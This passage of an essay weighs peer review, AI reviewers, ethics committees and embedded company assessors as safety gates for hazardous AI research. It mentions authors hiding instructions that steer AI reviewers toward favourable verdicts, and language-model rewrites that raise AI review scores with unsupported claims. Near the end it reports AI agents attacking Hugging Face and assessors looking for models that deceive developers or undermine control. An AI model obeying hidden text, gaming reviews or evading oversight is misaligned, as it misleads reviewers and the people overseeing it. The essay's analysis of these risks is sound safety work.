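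Other conferences have used AI to help people write papers or reviews. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) describes several of these trials. At NeurIPS 2024, a language model helped authors with the conference checklist, and the researchers who ran the trial found it helpful but easy to game. At ICLR 2025, 27% of referees who received AI feedback on their reviews updated them. That is more encouraging than the results of emailed reminders at medical journals, but a referee can update a review without mentioning harm.

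To compare the two kinds of prompting, the NeurIPS 2026 organisers randomly assigned volunteer reviewers to work without AI, with open-ended AI help or with structured AI help. Area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which kind of help each reviewer had. This design can show whether structure improves reviews in general, but not how many hazards all three groups missed.

### Similar reviews and easy gaming

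AI reviews are cheap enough that a conference could order ten for every paper, but the benefit would depend on how much the reviews differed. Kim and colleagues found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21.0% of criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of human reviewers under the same measure. About a quarter of the AI criticisms had no human counterpart, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel brings in new concerns, though each additional one brings in fewer.

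Baumann and colleagues also found that AI reviewers write similar reviews, both of the same paper and across papers. In a simulation with 60 ICLR papers, the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the conference's own reviews each appeared in fewer than 1%. AI reviewers could easily ask a stock question about societal impact too, but it would be no more useful than a stock impact statement.

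Different models catch some different errors, as the pooled results from Litvak and Nguyen and colleagues show. But they all missed the same seven deletions, so agreement among AI reviewers that a paper has no unexamined hazard would be weak reassurance.

Authors can also adapt their papers to an AI reviewer. Baumann and colleagues gave a language model each of the 60 papers along with an AI review and asked it to rewrite the paper without any new experiments. The rewrites cost about $0.25 per paper and raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale. Most changes were stylistic, such as more cautious or emphatic wording, and some added interpretations that the results did not support.

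The study measured scores and did not test whether rewriting hides a fault. Still, the web agent's developers could use the same method to answer a complaint about missing hazard analysis. A language model could write them a page with a table, grades and mitigations. The page might name the right hazards, and an author who read it carefully could learn something. But nobody would have tested whether the mitigations work, so an AI reviewer that checks only the text could pass a paper that describes safeguards nobody has implemented.

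Some authors have gone further and hidden instructions in their papers telling AI reviewers to respond favourably. Most conferences forbid this and reject papers when they detect it. Teo and colleagues found that current review systems remain vulnerable to manipulation. An AI reviewer that obeys hidden text in a paper has the same weakness as the invented web agent, and that text could make it overlook the hazard.

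## Could conference review work as a real safety gate?

Suppose a conference receives 20,000 submissions and 400 of them (2%) lack a hazard analysis they need. Nobody has measured how many of those papers a real gate would stop, but rates from earlier studies allow rough illustrations. At NeurIPS 2021, each of two committees flagged about 13% of the papers the other had flagged, and reviewers wrongly flagged 1% to 2% of submissions. Two more pairs of rates, one for harms reporting and one for trial registration, come from Chauvin's novices, who checked medical trials with a structured form.

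| Source of the rates | Sensitivity / specificity | Faulty papers caught, of 400 | Other papers flagged, of 19,600 | Share of flags that are correct | Ethics reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2021 committees | 13% / 98–99% | 52 | about 200–390 | 12–21% | about 100–180 |
| Novices checking harms | 97.2% / 8.3% | 389 | about 17,970 | 2.1% | about 7,300 |
| Novices checking registration | 88.9% / 95.1% | 356 | about 960 | 27% | about 530 |

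The last column assumes that two ethics reviewers read each flagged paper and that each reviewer takes five papers.

At the NeurIPS rates, a conference could easily staff the gate, but 348 of the 400 papers would get past it. That figure assumes a sensitivity of 13%, which is uncertain. The 2021 flags are compatible with anything from 5% to about 33%, which would mean catching between 20 and 133 papers.

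At the harms rates, 2.1% of flags would be correct, barely better than the 2% from flagging papers at random. The conference would also need more than ten times the 641 ethics reviewers that NeurIPS listed in 2025.

The gate might be worth running only at the registration rates. It would then miss 44 papers, and a conference the size of NeurIPS could find enough reviewers. But nobody has yet made judging a hazard analysis as simple as looking for a registration number.

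Resubmission makes all three gates weaker. A paper gets through if any one of the conferences its authors try fails to notice the omission. At 13% detection, the share of faulty papers that pass within two attempts is

1 − 0.13² ≈ 98%.

At the registration rate it is 21%, rising to 30% within three attempts. To keep 90% of faulty papers out through three attempts, each conference would have to catch 96.5% of them (the cube root of 0.9). These figures assume that each conference catches faulty papers independently. If conferences tend to catch the same papers, fewer get through on the second attempt, but at least 87% still get through because the first conference misses them.

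### Asking more of ordinary referees

The best-known proposal for using peer review this way dates from 2018. In *It's Time to Do Something*, Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) urged referees in computing to require that papers consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative. They compare computing's habit of describing only benefits to a medical literature that ignores side effects. Any referee could start doing this without waiting for a conference to change its rules.

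Much depends on what counts as "reasonable". As a generous starting point, Hecht and colleagues suggest that authors should address a negative impact if it is relevant to their paper and has had significant media coverage. This makes the question less vague and closer to a factual one, so for well-known harms, referees might approach the registration rates. For the invented web agent, the rule would probably cover hidden text on web pages but not the new trick for passing bot tests.

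Hecht and colleagues did not intend their proposal to keep dangerous papers out. They say a conference should publish a paper even if both its authors and its referees expect it to do more harm than good. An author who admits a severe hazard has done what the referee asked. Hecht and colleagues would instead discourage harmful research by having universities consider a researcher's choice of projects in hiring and promotion, and by having referees be very critical of grant proposals that are likely to do net harm.

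Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) goes further and describes a scoring system that could lead to rejection. The conference would keep a list of risks and give each one a weight for how dangerous its consequences are. Each referee picks the risks that apply to a paper and scores their likelihood from 0 to 5. With *n* referees, the paper's total is

*R* = (1/*n*) Σᵣ Σₖ *w*ₖ *l*ᵣₖ,

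where *w*ₖ is the weight of risk *k* and *l*ᵣₖ is the likelihood that referee *r* gives it. Above a set threshold, the conference could reject the paper, send it to outside experts or publish it under stricter requirements.

Averaging the scores is a serious weakness because it dilutes a warning from a single referee, and ethics flags usually come from only one. Suppose one of three referees notices that hidden text could hijack the web agent, a risk with a weight of 10, and scores its likelihood at 5. The other two miss the risk and list nothing, so the paper's total is 50/3, or about 17. An image classifier with four minor risks, each with a weight of 2 and scored at 3 by all three referees, would total 24. A threshold of 20 would stop the classifier and pass the web agent.

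A conference could fix this by acting on the highest score any referee gives a severe risk, though it would then get more false alarms. The institute suggests tracking false positives and adjusting the system over time, but a conference would first have to check which flags were right. The institute also recommends keeping a record of papers rejected for their risks.

### A committee for every paper

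Both of those schemes still rely on technical referees to think of the hazard. A conference could avoid this by having an ethics committee read every submission. At the workload assumed above, 20,000 submissions would require a committee of 8,000 people.

Cranor and colleagues recommend a separate committee, smaller and more multidisciplinary than the main one, to review only the papers that referees have flagged. This keeps the workload manageable but doesn't improve the referees' flagging, which is the weakest step. If referees detect 13% of problem papers, only 52 reach the committee, and it can't catch more than those however good it is.

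Between these two options, a conference could ask authors factual questions, such as whether they will release model weights or whether their system can spend money, and use the answers to choose which papers the committee reads. As an invented example, suppose this selects 3,000 papers that include 90% of the 400, and the committee recognises the omission in 80% of those. It would then catch 288 papers, or 72%, using 1,200 reviewers. An equally skilled committee reading all 20,000 would catch 320. Selection would therefore miss 32 more papers but save most of the work, though it depends on good questions and honest answers.

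The 80% may also be optimistic, given how little NeurIPS ethics reviewers agreed about whether authors had acknowledged a problem.

### Making a flag follow the paper

Nishi and colleagues propose that authors who resubmit a paper confidentially tell the new conference about any earlier ethics flag. The resubmitting authors would name the type of concern and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the criticism. An independent ethics reviewer would then reassess the concern. The technical referees and area chair would not learn the earlier scores or the name of the earlier conference, and the new conference would be free to reach a different verdict.

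Disclosure would deal with the promise in the web agent paper's rebuttal, which its authors could otherwise forget after a rejection. It lowers the share of papers that pass much more, proportionally, when the first conference has a high detection rate. At 13% detection, that conference flags 52 of the 400 papers. If all their authors disclose the flag and the next ethics reviewer always upholds it, those 52 stay out, but the other 348 have no flag to disclose. The share passing within two attempts falls from 98% to 87%. At the registration rate, it falls from 21% to 11%.

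Conferences would also need a way to catch authors who don't disclose an earlier rejection. ICLR makes its reviews public, so another conference could look them up, but other conferences would have to share private records. The Montreal institute suggested a more open version, in which authors say where they submitted the work before, why it was rejected and what they did about it. That would be easier to check, but referees who know that another conference rejected a paper may read it less generously.

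### Review before the money arrives

Nishi and colleagues also want conferences to require an ethics submission early in a project, before the full paper. The Montreal institute similarly suggests that researchers publish their expected results and social impacts before they begin. Neither idea has been tested in a trial, but Stanford University has tried early review through research funding.

Funders often ask about impact already, but according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, their wording tends to emphasise public benefit, so applicants have little incentive to mention harm. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review asks specifically about harm. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review's first year, when it worked with a large AI funding programme at the university.

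Applicants wrote at least a page on the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and on what they would do about those risks. The programme first decided on merit which proposals it wanted to fund. At least two members of a faculty panel then read each of these, including someone from the broad field and someone with a different perspective. The panel could approve a proposal, comment on it or ask for a reply, and the programme withheld the money until the process was over.

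| First-year result | Figure |
|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 41 (6 large, 35 small) |
| Asked to respond to the panel | All 6 large, 10 small |
| Small proposals where the panel raised an issue the applicants had not | 26 of 35 (74%) |
| Proposals the panel finally supported | 41 |
| Surveyed researchers who said the review influenced their design | 58% |

The 74% is encouraging because the reviewers noticed issues that applicants had left out, even though the applicants had just written about risks. It doesn't measure sensitivity, though, because nobody knows how many important issues the panel missed or how many of the new ones mattered. For example, one group studying sea levels explained that a question about nearby indigenous communities rested on a misunderstanding of how sea level works, and the panel accepted the answer.

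The 58% is also an uncertain measure of the effect on the research. Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the programme's web page, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, and researchers were judging the influence on their own work. In interviews with 16 of them, four (25%) could name a concrete change, including one who had reorganised the project around privacy. Six more expected to make changes later, since their projects had barely started. The 25% is not far from the 17% of flagged ICLR papers whose authors changed the research, although the two studies measured different things.

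Timing seems to matter. One researcher said the panel's concerns were about data collection, which was already finished. Data collection is also usually finished by the time a conference referee sees a paper.

Some of the panel's decisions were lenient. Applicants proposing AI to interpret satellite images acknowledged that authoritarian states might use it for surveillance. The panel pointed out that naming this danger did nothing to prevent it, but approved the project without asking for a reply. When asked how employers might misuse a project on sensing stress at work, the applicants mainly described how they would protect the data. The panel settled for a commitment to explain the importance of privacy in their papers. At least one panel member wanted to veto several projects, but the panel supported all 41.

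A conference could not easily copy this process. If it asked for replies at the rate the panel did for small proposals, 20,000 papers would lead to about 5,700 conversations. Bernstein and colleagues expect that even growing from 40 proposals to 100 or 400 would require changes, and suggest that staff could screen out about half. The review also reaches only researchers who want the funding, so a company that pays for its own research would never go through it.

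### Reviewing claims that a model is safe

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) focuses more on company research. It addresses claims in papers that a highly capable model is safe enough, falls below a danger threshold or has adequate safeguards. Readers often can't check these claims because the company has withheld the test questions, the scoring rules or the model.

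Authors would have to list every safety claim in a "claim inventory", with the exact version of the system tested, the test conditions and the evidence needed to check the claim. They would publish that evidence unless doing so would be dangerous, in which case a confidential panel of five to seven independent experts would examine it and state publicly whether it is adequate. If the panel can't see the evidence either, the authors could mention the result as background but could not use it to argue that the model is fit for release. Penalties would range from a request for revision to rejection without review.

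Referees can easily check much of this. A missing test description, like a missing registration number, is easier to spot than an inadequate discussion of harm. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore propose starting with the inventory alone, which needs no new panel. They estimate that most authors would need a few minutes to confirm that the rules do not apply to them, and that the rest might need several hours.

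The confidential panel would begin with at most five papers per conference, about 1% of the 400 in the illustration. It could matter only if someone had already picked out the most dangerous papers.

A deeper problem for catching missing hazard analyses is that the rules apply only to authors who say something about safety. They cover a paper if it argues that a model is safe enough or reports any test of certain dangerous abilities, such as autonomous hacking or helping with biological weapons. The developers of the web agent made no such claim and ran no such test, so they would answer "no" to the opening question and carry on. Authors who did examine the danger would face hours of extra work. To avoid rewarding authors for leaving safety out, a conference that adopted the inventory would also need a rule about which systems require a hazard analysis.

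### Objections to a gate

Critics worry that any requirement will produce boilerplate. Hecht and colleagues expected this but argued that stock statements would still be better than papers that never mention harm. That is fair if the aim is to start a habit, but in a safety gate, a stock paragraph can make a paper with no analysis look as if it has passed a check. The Stanford panel found applicants doing something similar, naming a risk and then arguing that it was unlikely. The organisers responded by asking how the project's design would reduce each risk. A reviewer can compare that answer with the rest of the proposal, which makes an empty answer easier to spot.

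Another objection is that neither authors nor referees are qualified to predict how people will use a technology. Hecht and colleagues answer that researchers already make such predictions when they promise benefits in grant applications, and that some harms, such as the effect of self-driving vehicles on jobs, were obvious years ahead. This is a good reply to an author who refuses to speculate at all, but it is less useful for a referee who has never heard of a particular attack. Neither training nor goodwill will give the referee that knowledge before the review deadline. Vishwarupe and colleagues concede this for the most specialised tests, which they would pass to experts.

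Researchers also fear that a gate would discourage valuable work. Several Stanford interviewees, mainly engineers, were wary of letting the panel reject proposals. One thought ethical concerns about a result could make it more important to investigate. The Montreal institute adds that strict norms could hurt newcomers from countries with little AI research, who may not know the unwritten rules. Bernstein and colleagues reply that applicants can still seek money elsewhere, but admit this defence would weaken if many funders adopted the same review.

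How much a gate would discourage research depends on the number of false alarms and how much each one burdens authors. At the registration rates, reviewers would unnecessarily flag about 960 sound papers. Having to write a page explaining why the hazard is small would be a nuisance, but rejecting every flagged paper would cause about 960 groups to lose months of work to stop 356 papers. It would therefore make sense to ask for an explanation first and reject papers only for severe hazards that the authors can't or won't address.

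The hardest objection to answer is that authors will publish elsewhere. The Montreal institute doubts that a "black market" in risky research would grow, because most AI researchers need publications at recognised venues for their careers. But researchers can post a preprint first and still get the career benefit if a conference accepts the paper.

A better reply is that acceptance lends a paper authority. The institute argues that rejected work gets less attention, and that readers and journalists are less likely to question work a respected venue has approved. Vishwarupe and colleagues likewise expect companies to accept stricter rules because they want the credibility of peer review. If so, a conference keeps some influence over authors even after they post a preprint. But the same argument counts against a weak gate, because at 13% detection, hundreds of papers with an unexamined hazard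 could appear to have passed a safety check.

### Assessors inside the companies

Since late 2026, some outside reviewers have worked inside AI companies, where they can see models long before anyone writes a paper. Anthropic and OpenAI promised this kind of access in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught that incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, later became one of OpenAI's assessors.

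Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the non-profit that had helped investigate the attack. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six people received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish but can require them to remove some sensitive details.

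METR's first report under this arrangement shows how much those removals can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to say that evidence had been removed and which conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, unlike a referee reading a paper that never mentions its hazards, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence.

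OpenAI's programme is more divided, with four assessors named in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them during training, testing and internal use. Apollo has the right to explain publicly the limits it worked under. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception.

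Safety researchers told NPR that this fell well short of the access promised in September (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx values conversations with staff because they "help you find your blind spots", and a reviewer needs the same help to notice an omission. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to act without being forced to, but agrees that the programme does not meet the original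 promise.

These assessors have far better information than a conference referee and arrive early enough to affect an experiment or a release. They also examine the system itself, so they may still find a hazard that the developers left out of a document. But nobody has measured what share of hazards they find, and an assessor whose agreement covers deception tests may have no reason to check whether fraudsters could use the same model.

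Access alone does not make embedded assessors a safety gate either. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A conference can at least refuse to publish a paper. Embedded assessors also cover only the companies that invite them, which leaves out the university group with a web agent to release. Even at OpenAI, Transluce's pilot runs six weeks and Apollo's four months, so anyone who wants the same scrutiny of a later model will have to negotiate it again.
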